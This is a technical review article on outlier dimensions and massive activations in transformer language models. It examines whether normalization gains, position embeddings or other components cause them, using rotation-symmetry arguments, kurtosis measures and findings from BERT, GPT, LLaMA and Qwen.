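# Outlier dimensions in transformers: do normalization gains or optimizers cause them?

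## The residual stream and why no single coordinate should matter

Outlier dimensions are a few fixed coordinates in a transformer's internal vectors whose values are many times larger than those of the other coordinates on most words of most inputs. Transformers are the type of neural network behind GPT, LLaMA, BERT and most other language models. Outliers make it harder to store a model's numbers with few bits, because one huge value widens the range those bits have to cover. They are also a theoretical puzzle, because the architecture seems to give no coordinate a role that the others lack. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) asked why outliers line up with coordinates at all, and separated this from the more obvious question of what the outliers represent.

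A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector of $d$ numbers for each. The width $d$ is 768 in many small models and several thousand in large ones. The vectors then pass through alternating attention and feed-forward layers. Attention layers bring in information from the vectors of other tokens, while feed-forward layers work on each token alone. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes each layer as reading the token's current vector, computing an update and adding it back. The running sum is the residual stream, and each of its $d$ entries is a channel. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses those scores to predict the next token.

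No layer reads a channel by itself, because the matrices it reads and writes through mix all $d$ channels. Attention reads the vector through query, key and value matrices, a feed-forward layer reads it through an input matrix, and both write back through an output matrix. Inside a feed-forward layer, however, a nonlinear function acts on each number of a hidden vector separately. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, call a basis (a choice of coordinate axes) privileged when something in the architecture, such as this nonlinearity, makes its axes special. They add that a privileged basis may encourage features to line up with the axes but does not guarantee it.

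More recent work also applies the term to the outcome of training. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, uses it for specific axes whose statistics differ from the rest, and holds that the stream has no rotational preference before training starts. Outlier dimensions fit this usage better than the earlier one, because the architecture singles out almost nothing in the stream, yet a few axes stand out after training.

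### The rotation argument

Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning $Q^\top Q = I$. Multiplying by $Q$ rotates or reflects a vector and leaves its length alone. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, a method for shrinking trained models, prove that the following substitution leaves a transformer's output exactly as it was, provided its normalization does no more than divide each vector by its length. With token vectors written as rows,

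$$W_{\text{embed}} \to W_{\text{embed}}\,Q,\qquad W_{\text{in}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{in}},\qquad W_{\text{out}} \to W_{\text{out}}\,Q,\qquad W_{\text{head}} \to Q^\top W_{\text{head}}.$$

Here $W_{\text{in}}$ stands for every matrix that reads the stream, $W_{\text{out}}$ for every matrix that writes to it, and $W_{\text{head}}$ for the unembedding. The rotation also applies to biases on the output side but leaves those on the input side unchanged.

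We can prove this by following a vector through the network, starting from $xQ$ in the new model instead of $x$. Normalization divides by the length, and since $\|xQ\| = \|x\|$, the result is the old normalized vector times $Q$. The layer then computes $xQ\,Q^\top W_{\text{in}} = xW_{\text{in}}$, so its attention scores and hidden activations are unchanged. Its output is $zQ$ instead of $z$, and adding this to the residual stream gives $xQ + zQ = (x+z)Q$. The same argument applies to each layer up to the unembedding, where $Q^\top$ cancels the rotation, leaving the logits unchanged.

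Without normalization, $Q$ could be any invertible matrix, with its inverse in place of the transpose. Because normalization divides by the vector's length, $Q$ must preserve length. *ARO*, a paper on training algorithms by Gong, Zazo and colleagues (2026), explains that every layer must also use the same $Q$, because each layer's output is added to the stream and the two have to be in the same coordinates. They checked both conditions on a randomly initialized transformer of about a million parameters by measuring the largest change in its next-token probabilities. One shared rotation changed essentially nothing, while a separate random rotation for each matrix changed the predictions significantly.

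The symmetry also holds in a trained network running in ordinary floating-point arithmetic. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah rotated a trained model that used a basis-independent normalization and found that its loss, about 3.02 nats, rose on average by far less than the difference between two random seeds.

So every trained transformer of this kind belongs to an infinite family of models that compute the same function and therefore have the same training loss. A large value that occupies a single channel in one of these models is spread across the whole vector in almost all the others.

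Independent training runs might then end up in unrelated orientations, and there is some evidence that they do. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) compares nine copies of Pythia-70m, a small open language model, trained from different seeds, and finds that the best rotation from one copy's stream to another's resembles a uniformly random one. Its distance from the identity matrix matches the expected $\sqrt{2d}$ to within 0.1%. This is limited evidence against special coordinates, because the squared distance for any orthogonal matrix $Q$ is $2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(Q)$. The match therefore requires only a trace near zero, which a random reshuffling of the channels would also give. A handful of outlier channels among hundreds would barely affect the comparison.

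### What normalization adds

The proof assumed a normalization that only divides by length. Real ones do more. LayerNorm, the older form, computes for each channel $i$

$$\text{LayerNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i-\mu}{\sigma} + \beta_i,\qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_j x_j,\qquad \sigma^2 = \frac1d\sum_j (x_j-\mu)^2,$$

and RMSNorm, which LLaMA uses, drops the mean and the bias:

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x)_i = \gamma_i\,\frac{x_i}{\text{RMS}(x)},\qquad \text{RMS}(x) = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_j x_j^2}.$$

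Implementations add a tiny constant to avoid division by zero. The gains $\gamma_i$ start at 1 and the biases $\beta_i$ at 0, and training adjusts both.

Mean subtraction breaks the rotational symmetry by deleting the component of $x$ along the vector $(1,1,\dots,1)$. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason why LayerNorm, unlike RMSNorm without gains, does not commute with every rotation. But the all-ones vector makes the same angle with all $d$ coordinate axes, and LayerNorm without gains treats all the remaining directions alike. Mean subtraction therefore gives no reason for a large value to settle in one channel. Its effect is also small in practice. When Gong and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with LayerNorm in their test, the shared rotation still changed the predictions very little. Gains normally equal 1 at initialization, so that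 result probably measures only the effect of mean subtraction, not that of trained gains.

The bias is a fixed vector added to another vector, and the two can be rotated together, so holding one number per channel does not tie the bias to a particular set of coordinates.

The gain is the serious exception. Multiplying channel 1 by $\gamma_1$, channel 2 by $\gamma_2$ and so on stretches space along the coordinate axes, and stretching before a rotation differs from stretching after it unless the gains are equal. Whether this matters for the finished model depends on where the normalization stands. The two usual arrangements are

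$$\text{pre-norm: } x \leftarrow x + F(\text{Norm}(x)),\qquad\qquad \text{post-norm: } x \leftarrow \text{Norm}(x + F(x)),$$

where $F$ is an attention or feed-forward layer. BERT and the original transformer are post-norm. GPT-2, LLaMA and most later models are pre-norm, so each layer normalizes its own copy of the stream and the stream itself passes by untouched.

In a pre-norm model one can remove the gain without changing the output. Write $\hat{x}$ for the centred and divided vector, before gain and bias. A layer that reads it through a matrix $W$ with bias $b$ computes

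$$(\hat{x}\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma) + \beta)\,W + b \;=\; \hat{x}\,\big(\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)\,W\big) + (\beta W + b).$$

Row $i$ of the new matrix is row $i$ of the old one times $\gamma_i$, and the normalization no longer has a gain or a bias. Ferrando and colleagues derive this folding in an appendix. Ashkboos and colleagues apply it to real models. They also move the mean subtraction into the embedding and each output matrix, so the stream always has mean zero. This turns a LayerNorm model into an RMSNorm model without gains, which the theorem covers. *QuaRot* (2024), a quantization method that rotates pre-norm models to remove their outliers, folds the gains away first for this reason.

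Post-norm models do not allow this shortcut because the gain multiplies the stream itself, including the part that bypasses the next layer on its way to the following addition. Folding $\gamma$ into the next weight matrix corrects the layer's input but leaves the bypass wrong. BERT's gains therefore act on the stream itself, coordinate by coordinate. Without gains, the position of the norm makes no difference, and Ashkboos and colleagues write their proof for a stream that the network normalizes after each addition.

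However, folding applies to a finished model. During training, $\gamma$ and $W$ are separate parameters, and the gradient for $\gamma_i$ comes only through channel $i$. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) therefore lists per-channel gains among the things that can make a rotation more than a change of coordinates, along with an unembedding matrix that stays frozen during training. The optimizer may matter too, since Adam, the usual choice, scales the step for each stored number separately. The rotation argument proves that a pre-norm transformer never needs aligned outliers to compute its function, but it doesn't settle whether training favours them on the way to that function.

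A norm that also avoids the problem during training is useful for experiments. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah use RMSNorm with one learned multiplier $\alpha$ for all channels, which is the same operation in every orthonormal basis. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* (He, Noci and colleagues, 2024) also considers a version with no learned multiplier.

Even with per-channel gains, the model is symmetric under permutation, since reordering the channels together with their gains only relabels them. The architecture therefore can't explain why one particular channel became the outlier and its neighbour did not, and that difference presumably comes from the random initial weights. We still need to explain why the large values end up in so few channels.

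### Size and alignment

Suppose that a token's vector has a large component $v$ along a unit vector $u$. Why $v$ is large and why $u$ lies along a coordinate axis are separate questions. The function the network computes could explain the size, for example if the network does something useful with one large component. But it cannot explain the alignment in a pre-norm model, because by the rotation argument the component would be just as useful along any other direction.

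Alignment with a single coordinate also doesn't happen by chance. The squared entries of $u$ sum to 1, so in a random orientation a typical entry has size about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or about 1/28 when $d = 768$. A component of 50 along $u$ would then add less than 2 to a typical channel, and nobody looking at the channels one at a time would notice it.

An explanation of outlier dimensions has to cover both, and a theory can easily explain one but not the other. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) also warns against conflating two properties, but they are different ones, namely an outlier's size and its structure, such as whether the same channel stays the largest from layer to layer. It measures size by excess kurtosis, which is common but slightly misleading because kurtosis also depends on the coordinates.

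### Measuring outliers

Kurtosis describes how heavy the tails of a set of numbers are. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah take the $d$ entries of one token's vector as the set, compute

$$\text{kurtosis}(x) = \frac{\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_i (x_i-\mu)^2\right)^2},$$

and average over many tokens. Gaussian numbers give 3. Their case for 3 as the baseline is that, if no basis is privileged, each feature points in a random direction. The entries of a random direction in a high-dimensional space behave like independent Gaussian draws, and a sum of Gaussian draws is Gaussian again. Many papers subtract the 3 and report excess kurtosis, for which the baseline is 0.

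He and colleagues use the same word for another quantity. They first compute each channel's root-mean-square value $s_j$ over all tokens, and then take

$$\text{Kurt} = \frac{\frac1d\sum_j s_j^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j s_j^2\right)^2}.$$

This equals 1 when all channels are equally large and approaches $d$ when one channel dominates. They also report the max-median ratio, which is the largest absolute value in a token's vector divided by the median absolute value, usually averaged over tokens. The ratio is at least 1 and has no upper limit.

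Suppose a residual vector has 768 channels of Gaussian noise with unit variance, and one more channel that holds the value 50 on every token. The squares sum to about 3,268. The fourth powers sum to about 6.25 million, nearly all from the large entry, so the per-token kurtosis is roughly $(6{,}252{,}000/769)\,/\,(3{,}268/769)^2 \approx 450$. Rotating all the vectors by the same random matrix spreads the 50 across the channels, with a contribution of about 1.8 to each, and every channel then looks Gaussian with a standard deviation near 2.

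| Measure | 50 in one channel | Same vectors after a random rotation | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-token kurtosis | about 450 | about 3 | about 3 |
| Excess kurtosis | about 447 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Kurtosis of per-channel root-mean-square values | about 450 | about 2.2 | about 1 |
| Max-median ratio | about 74 | about 5 | about 5 |

Real activations behave much the same way. *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (2026) reports that in Llama-3.2-3B, a rotation lowers the excess kurtosis of the vectors entering the query, key and value matrices from 24.41 to −0.02. For the input to the feed-forward output matrix, a hidden vector outside the residual stream, excess kurtosis drops from 222.17 to −0.06. Both averages exclude the attention-sink position, the token (usually the first) that draws much of the attention whatever the query.

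The two versions of kurtosis can disagree badly when an extreme value occurs at only a few tokens. If the special channel in the example instead holds ordinary noise except at one token in a thousand, where it reaches 1,500, the average per-token kurtosis is below 4, close to the Gaussian value. The per-channel kurtosis is about 430, nearly the same as when the channel is large at every token. Numbers from different papers therefore can't be compared without knowing which formula was used and whether the activations were measured before or after a normalization. Dividing each token's vector by its length doesn't change the per-token kurtosis or the max-median ratio, but it can change the per-channel kurtosis because it gives every token the same weight in the average. In this example, RMSNorm without gains would shrink the 1,500 to about 28 and leave ordinary tokens almost unchanged, and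 the per-channel kurtosis would fall from about 430 to about 1. A gain can change all of these measures.

A low kurtosis doesn't settle much either. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah point out that a kurtosis of 3 is compatible with a privileged basis if the features have Gaussian activations. In the rotated column of the table, the component of 50 keeps its full size. The vectors are as long as before, about 57 against 28 for noise alone, but the per-token kurtosis and the max-median ratio are those of pure noise. The per-channel kurtosis is 2.2, compared with 1 for noise, but for a single component in a random orientation it cannot rise much above 3, however large the component grows. If a new optimizer or norm lowers a trained model's kurtosis, the large component may have shrunk, or it may only have rotated away from the axes. Telling these apart requires a quantity that doesn't depend on the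 choice of axes, such as the length of the average vector or the variance along the largest principal component.

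## What has been measured in BERT, GPT, LLaMA and later models

### BERT and RoBERTa

The first close studies of outlier dimensions dealt with BERT and its relatives, which learn by guessing missing words. In *BERT Busters*, Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021) searched for outliers in the parameters, not the activations. BERT is post-norm, so each layer ends in a LayerNorm with its own gains and biases. The researchers counted a dimension as an outlier if its gain and bias both lay at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 768 channels, two dimensions met this criterion, 308 and 381. The researchers loosened it for two of the six models, requiring only a third of the layers for BERT-large and two standard deviations for RoBERTa.

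One test of whether these dimensions matter is to set their gain and bias to zero in every layer, which holds them at zero in each layer's output. For the two dimensions of BERT-base, this changes 48 of about 110 million parameters, or 0.00004%. BERT-base's loss on Wikipedia text rose from 2.30 to 4.53, while zeroing two random dimensions gave 2.31. RoBERTa's loss rose from 1.99 to 7.85.

The damage also appeared on GLUE, a set of language tests for which the model first gets extra training, called fine-tuning. On MNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 84.1% to 56.2%. The paper's headline figure of 44 points comes from STS-B, where the model rates how similar two sentences are and the score is a correlation, not an accuracy. Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*,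 repeated the experiment with five fine-tuning runs per task. Average MNLI accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 84.5% to 58.4%. The STS-B score fell from 89.0 to 35.7, but with a standard deviation of 15 points between runs.

Large parameters alone don't have this effect. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed the 24 largest gains anywhere in BERT-base, along with their biases, the loss reached only 2.74. Unlike these, dimensions 308 and 381 are unusual in layer after layer. The network can also learn to work without them, since removing both before fine-tuning, instead of after it, lowered scores by only 0.7 to 2.9 points per task. The large drops therefore show how heavily a finished network depends on these dimensions, but they don't show that the tasks require them.

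This method selects dimensions by their gains and biases, so the large gains at BERT's outliers are partly a result of that selection and aren't independent evidence that gains cause the outliers.

In *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, Luo, Kulmizev and Mao (2021) studied activations by running 20,000 sentences through BERT-base and RoBERTa-base and collecting over 3.5 million token vectors from each. In BERT, channel 557 had the smallest value in 96.60% of vectors. In RoBERTa, channel 588 had the largest value in every vector, and channel 77 had the smallest in 88.19%. These channels dominate the geometry of the vectors. Two random RoBERTa tokens have a cosine similarity above 0.5 in every layer after the first, and zeroing the outlier channels brings it close to 0.

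For RoBERTa the two methods agree, since Puccetti and colleagues found the same channels, 77 and 588, from the LayerNorm parameters. For BERT one method gives channel 557 and the other gives 308 and 381, probably because the studies used different copies of the model. Kovaleva and colleagues found the outliers in different positions in two published versions of BERT-base, and a RoBERTa that Luo and colleagues trained from scratch had its main outlier in channel 81. Such variation between separately trained models is expected from the permutation symmetry of the architecture.

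### Links to position and word frequency

Both groups also looked at what the outlier channels respond to. Luo and colleagues noticed that BERT's embedding for the first position in a text, a learned vector added to the first token, already has its minimum in channel 557. They trained one RoBERTa with such position embeddings and one without, and the one without had no outliers. But that model had no information about word order, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) was 354.0 instead of 4.3. It may lack outliers just because it learned so little.

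Puccetti and colleagues proposed word frequency as an explanation for outlier channels. They correlated the size of each outlier channel at a token with the token's frequency in the training text. The correlation peaked at 0.5 in the pre-trained BERT-base, so frequency accounts for at most a quarter of the variance. After fine-tuning on MNLI, the peak was 0.3. Random channels had much lower correlations. Of the two outlier channels, channel 381 tracked frequency most closely in layers 4 to 6, where removing it did the most harm. Channel 308 tracked frequency in the early layers, but removing it did the most harm in the late ones.

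To test for a causal link, Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of a smaller BERT from the same initial weights on differently prepared text. The first copy's text had a separator token after every sentence, and removing the model's main outlier lowered MNLI accuracy from 79.6% to 66.9%. The second copy saw about a tenth as many separators, and the same removal lowered accuracy from 79.2% to 47.4%. For the third, they replaced many frequent words with rare ones, and removing an outlier lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. This fits the frequency hypothesis, but the third model was also less accurate before any removal, at 76.8%, which they name as a limitation. The experiment also did not measure how large the outlier channels were.

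Word frequency can't be the whole explanation, because the same study found two outlier dimensions in a vision transformer, which takes image patches as input rather than words. Removing both dimensions lowered the model's accuracy on a 100-category image test from 92.5% to 84.9%.

### GPT-type models and the claim about 6.7 billion parameters

Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022) studied outliers in *LLM.int8()* because 8-bit storage was failing in large models. They counted a channel as an outlier if it reached a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25% of the layers and at 6% of the token positions. They chose 6 because keeping every channel above that threshold in 16-bit precision eliminated the loss of accuracy from 8-bit storage. They measured the vectors that enter the attention and feed-forward matrices. In a pre-norm model, these vectors have already passed through a normalization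 and its gains, so their values aren't directly comparable with those in the residual stream.

Values in ordinary channels of these models stay within about ±3.5. In a model with 6.7 billion parameters, a text of 2,048 tokens produced about 150,000 outlier values, all in the same six channels. Zeroing the outlier channels, at most seven per model, raised perplexity by 600 to 1,000%, while zeroing seven random channels raised it by 0.1%.

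| Model | Parameters | Perplexity | Outlier dimensions | Layers affected | Token positions affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 117M | 33.5 | 1 | 25% | 6% |
| Fairseq | 125M | 25.7 | 2 | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-2 | 1.5B | 21.0 | 2 | 41% | 35% |
| Fairseq | 1.3B | 15.9 | 4 | 64% | 47% |
| Fairseq | 2.7B | 14.4 | 5 | 52% | 18% |
| GPT-J | 6.0B | 13.8 | 6 | 62% | 28% |
| Fairseq | 6.7B | 13.3 | 6 | 100% | 75% |
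| Fairseq | 13B | 12.5 | 7 | 100% | 73% |

Dettmers and colleagues concluded from these figures that outliers spread to all layers suddenly, between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters. The evidence for a sharp threshold is weak because the rows on either side of the jump belong to different model families, GPT-J from EleutherAI and a series that Meta trained with its Fairseq software. Within the Fairseq series, the change occurs between 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, with no model in between and only one training run at each size. Dettmers and colleagues also say that the growth looks smooth when plotted against perplexity instead of size, and that perplexity is therefore the better predictor. The number of outlier dimensions fits this, since it never falls as perplexity improves. The shares of layers and tokens fit less well. They drop between perplexities of 15.9 and 14.4, then jump between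 13.8 and 13.3, so much of the smoothness comes from the curve drawn through the points.

Outlier dimensions also appear in models much smaller than 6.7 billion parameters. The table lists one or two at about 120 million, and the criteria keep that number low, because Dettmers and colleagues chose the layer and token thresholds so that their smallest model would show a single outlier. Larger models don't necessarily have larger outlier values. The median value of the most common outlier was −23 in the 125-million Fairseq model and −17 in GPT-J, which is almost fifty times larger. Even BERT-small, which has only four layers, has outliers, and removing them raises its loss from 2.26 to 2.93.

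Later training runs suggest the same. In *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found persistent outlier dimensions in LLaMA-style models of 2 billion parameters. A more modest claim still holds: in this set of models, the largest had outliers in every layer and at most tokens, while smaller ones had them in only some layers.

### Massive activations

The values in the last table are tens of times larger than typical ones. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes values thousands of times larger than typical ones, which occur at only a few tokens. It defines an activation as massive if its magnitude exceeds 100 and is at least about 1,000 times the median magnitude in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, the four largest values in a short sentence were 2,622, 1,547, 802 and 477, while the median was 0.2. All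 four were in channels 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In LLaMA2-13B, massive activations occurred only at the first token, in channels 2100 and 4743.

These values hardly depend on the input. In LLaMA2-7B they appear in the output of layer 2 and stay almost constant until layer 30. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set them to zero only at the layer where they first appear, perplexity became infinite and average accuracy on five multiple-choice and yes-no tests fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Replacing each value with its average over 100 texts instead kept perplexity at 5.47 and accuracy at 68.94%. The model's performance therefore depends on these large values being present but not on how they vary, so they act as constants stored in activations.

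Massive activations and outlier dimensions are easy to confuse because both involve large values in fixed channels. Using the thresholds from *LLM.int8()*, Sun, Chen and colleagues found 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, none of which had massive activations.

### How massive activations arise and lead to attention sinks

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced the values to one or two early layers in each of seven Llama and Qwen models. For LLaMA2-7B and 13B, these are layers 2 and 4, as in the 2024 study. The source is usually the feed-forward part, which in these models has the form known as SwiGLU:

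$$F(h) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}h)\odot (W_{\text{up}}h)\big),$$

where $h$ is the normalized token vector, now written as a column, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged. At the tokens in question SiLU changes its input very little, so each output is approximately a sum of products of two linear functions of $h$. This makes output channel $k$ a quadratic form, $h^\top S_k h$, with a symmetric matrix $S_k$ that depends only on the weights.

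In most channels $S_k$ has no exceptional eigenvalue. In the channels with massive activations, a single eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is orders of magnitude larger than the others. If $s$ is its unit eigenvector and $\theta$ the angle between $s$ and $h$, then

$$F(h)_k \approx \lambda_k\,(s^\top h)^2 = \lambda_k\, d\cos^2\theta,$$

because the normalized vector has length $\sqrt d$. Doubling the cosine quadruples the output. The affected channels also share almost the same $s$, which acts as a common trigger direction. A token that lines up with it produces extreme values in all of these channels at once, in ratios that the eigenvalues fix. Later layers add little to these channels, so the values persist in the stream until one or more layers near the end add similar values of the opposite sign.

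The first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every text, turning it towards the trigger $s$. To test this, Sun, Canziani and colleagues put every vocabulary item in first position, one at a time. In LLaMA2-7B, 31,887 of the 32,000 items produced massive activations, and the share was above 98% in all seven models. The same items rarely did so in later positions. Full stops and line breaks turn towards $s$ in a similar way, because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers.

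Normalization then turns the extreme values into attention sinks. A vector of width 4,096 with one entry of 2,500 and the others near 0.2 has a root-mean-square value of about 39. Dividing by that value reduces the large entry to 64 and the others to about 0.005. The next attention layer therefore receives nearly the same input from every token with massive activations, whatever word the token stands for, and computes nearly the same key. An attention head can learn queries that match this key, so that other tokens attend to these tokens by default.

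The account is based mainly on a close analysis of LLaMA2-7B, and the details differ in other models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens, changing one component at a time to find out which parts are necessary. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Change to the model | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
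|---|---|---|---|
| None (SwiGLU, pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Older feed-forward design (GELU) | 10.1 | 69.3% | 3,369 |
| Feed-forward part purely linear | 12.5 | 58.9% | 688 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Bounded function of each entry instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

Massive activations evidently don't require SwiGLU. The older feed-forward design produces values almost as large, and even a linear feed-forward part lets them build up gradually over several layers. Attention sinks don't require massive activations, since sinks are more common in the last row than in the unmodified model, although the largest activation is 25 times smaller. Massive activations are one way for sinks to form, and this happens to be how they form in pre-norm models with ordinary RMSNorm.

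The account also doesn't explain why training aligns the amplifier's output with one or two individual channels. It traces a large value in one channel of the stream to unusually large entries for that channel in $W_{\text{down}}$, but by the rotation argument, the amplifier would work equally well if it wrote to any other direction.

### Current models, and how the two phenomena come apart

Qiu and colleagues, most of them from Alibaba's Qwen team, surveyed four open-weight models from 2024 and 2025. They averaged the absolute value of each channel over tokens, layers and texts, sorted the channels by this average and plotted them. A persistent outlier dimension, which they call a residual sink, appears as a stripe across all tokens. The plot distinguishes a channel that is large everywhere from one that is extreme at a few tokens, which neither the average nor the per-channel kurtosis can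 do. They give no numerical cut-off for a residual sink.

Qwen3-235B has both massive activations and persistent outlier dimensions. At the first token, activations in channels 1806 and 1423 exceed 1,000. Channel 1423 is also large at most other tokens, but Qiu and colleagues report no such pattern for channel 1806. The two phenomena can therefore occur in the same channel, so their lack of overlap in LLaMA2 does not hold for all models. DeepSeek-V3 also has both, along with attention sinks.

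The other two models, Qwen3-Next and GPT-OSS, have persistent outlier dimensions without massive activations. Qwen3-Next multiplies its attention output by a learned gate, which weakens its attention sinks. Its largest activation is only 38.5, but channel 1572 stands out at every token. GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a learned attention sink that belongs to no token, so no real token has to serve as one.

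These models differ in many ways besides attention, so comparing them can't show by itself that the attention design is responsible. A controlled experiment in the same paper makes that explanation more plausible. Replacing softmax attention with a linear form in a 2-billion-parameter model lowered the largest activation from about 6,000 to 510. The change eliminated the massive activations but not the persistent outlier dimensions. According to Qiu and colleagues, the persistent dimensions exist because they perform a rescaling inside normalization.

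It is less clear how to classify BERT's outliers. By the definitions used here, they are outlier dimensions, because a channel that holds the minimum in 96.60% of all vectors is not confined to a few tokens. But they also influence which tokens attract attention. Puccetti and colleagues found that removing them from BERT-base also removes the vertical stripes in its attention maps, where most tokens attend to the same separator or punctuation mark. This gives some support to Qiu and colleagues, who largely equate BERT's outliers with massive activations.

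An explanation of massive activations therefore doesn't necessarily explain outlier dimensions, even when the two share a channel. Training experiments that report only the largest activation in the network have the same limitation, because in most LLaMA-style models that value comes from the first token and can fall from thousands to dozens while the persistent outliers remain.

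## The case that normalization gains cause the outliers

The normalization gain is the only operation on the residual stream of a standard transformer that multiplies each channel by its own number. A large gain could therefore explain both the size of an outlier and its alignment with a single channel. In early studies of BERT, researchers suspected the gains because the channels with extreme values also had extreme normalization parameters.

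### Extreme parameters in the same channels

Kovaleva and colleagues even defined the outliers as large normalization parameters, which then cause spikes in the output vectors. In BERT-base, up to 95% of tokens from a Wikipedia corpus had abnormally large values in the two channels with these parameters. Channel 308 stood out in most layers, and channel 381 mainly in layers 7 to 10. Gain and bias both contributed, in proportions that varied by layer. The large parameters emerged gradually, starting early in pre-training.

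The researchers also looked for other sources of the outliers. The same channels often had unusually large entries in other parts of the model, but zeroing those entries in the input embeddings or the linear layers did not significantly change performance or the output vectors. Zeroing the gains and biases at the end of each layer had badly damaged the model.

This comparison is less informative about causes than it looks. Setting a channel's gain and bias to zero removes the channel from BERT's residual stream for everything that follows, whereas zeroing a row of a query matrix only stops that matrix from using the channel. The experiment shows that the network depends on these channels, but the result would have been the same if something other than the gain had made them large.

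A better argument for the gains is that the extreme parameters recur in the same channel across layers. In a post-norm model, such gains can compound. This is easiest to see if the layers add nothing to the stream and the normalization is RMSNorm. Dividing a vector by its size leaves the ratio between any two channels unchanged, so only the gains affect that ratio. If one channel has gain $g$ in every normalization and the others have gain 1, then after $n$ normalizations its ratio to the others has grown by a factor of $g^n$. BERT-base normalizes twice in each of its 12 layers, so a gain of 1.2 would produce a factor of $1.2^{24} \approx 79$. Real layers write to the stream, which can weaken or strengthen this effect, but the example shows that moderate gains can be enough to produce an outlier if they recur in the same channel.

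### From the position embeddings upwards

Compounding doesn't account for the initial large value. Luo and colleagues proposed that it starts in the position embeddings. They found an extreme value in channel 557 of BERT's first position embedding. The other position embeddings lack it, as do the token embeddings and the segment embeddings, which mark whether a token belongs to the first or second sentence.

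They then looked at the gains in each layer's first normalization. Channel 557 has the largest gain in each of the first three layers and one of the six largest in each of the first ten. In their account, dividing by the vector's size removes the raw outlier, and the gain restores it. Because all tokens share the same gain, it enlarges channel 557 at every token, not only the first. The residual connections then carry the large values to the higher layers.

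This account is incomplete because a gain can only multiply the values it receives. At most positions, the embedding values in channel 557 are not unusual. If the normalized values in that channel were also ordinary, some positive and some negative, a large gain would spread them in both directions and would not make channel 557 the minimum in nearly all vectors. Something else has to push the channel in the same direction at nearly every token. The bias could do this, or attention could copy the value from the first token to the others.

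In RoBERTa, it is clearer where the outlier starts but less clear that the gain is the cause. From the fourth position onwards, channel 588 holds the largest value in 99.8% of the position embeddings, so the outlier enters at almost every token. In this channel, the bias stands out more than the gain and is among the two largest in the first normalization of every layer. The gain stands out in RoBERTa's other outlier channel, 77, where it is among the seven largest in the second normalization of layers 2 to 10. A bias can make a value large at every token, but by the rotation argument a fixed vector could do the same in any direction. For channel 588, we would still need to know why the bias concentrates on one coordinate.

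Luo and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict each token's position from its vector, and found that the outlier channels contributed most to the classifier's scores. They measured a channel's contribution as the absolute value of its weight times its activation. The classifier had no bias term, so a large and nearly constant channel could have served as a bias. A high contribution is therefore weak evidence that the channel carries information about position.

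The two BERT studies seem to conflict on the role of the embeddings. When Kovaleva and colleagues zeroed selected weights in the token, segment and position embeddings and in the normalization that follows, the distortion in later layers remained. But they changed an already trained model, whereas Luo and colleagues' strongest evidence comes from a RoBERTa they trained from scratch without position embeddings. The studies could both be right if the embeddings start the outliers during training and later layers learn to produce them independently.

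Outlier dimensions can form without position embeddings. A 1.2-billion-parameter pre-norm model trained by He and colleagues used rotary position encoding, which rotates the queries and keys inside attention and adds no position vector to the residual stream. The per-channel kurtosis in its second layer still peaked above 1,000, out of a possible 2,048.

### Moving the gain out of the normalization

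The most direct evidence that gains enlarge BERT's outliers comes from research on quantization. In *Outlier Suppression*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2022) examined a BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. At channel 308, both the gain and the normalized output were extreme. The outputs reached about −60, while the biases ranged only from about 0 to 3, so the researchers disregarded the biases and called the gain an amplifier.

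To take the amplifier out, they rewrote the last step of LayerNorm. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the value after centring and division,

$$\gamma_i\,\hat{x}_i + \beta_i \;=\; \gamma_i\left(\hat{x}_i + \frac{\beta_i}{\gamma_i}\right).$$

The normalization now outputs only the part in brackets, and the gain moves to the places that use this output. The next weight matrix absorbs it, as in the folding of pre-norm models. Folding alone fails on the bypass of a post-norm model, so the network multiplies by $\gamma_i$ explicitly there. The model still computes the same function, but the vector that needs rounding to a few bits no longer includes the gain.

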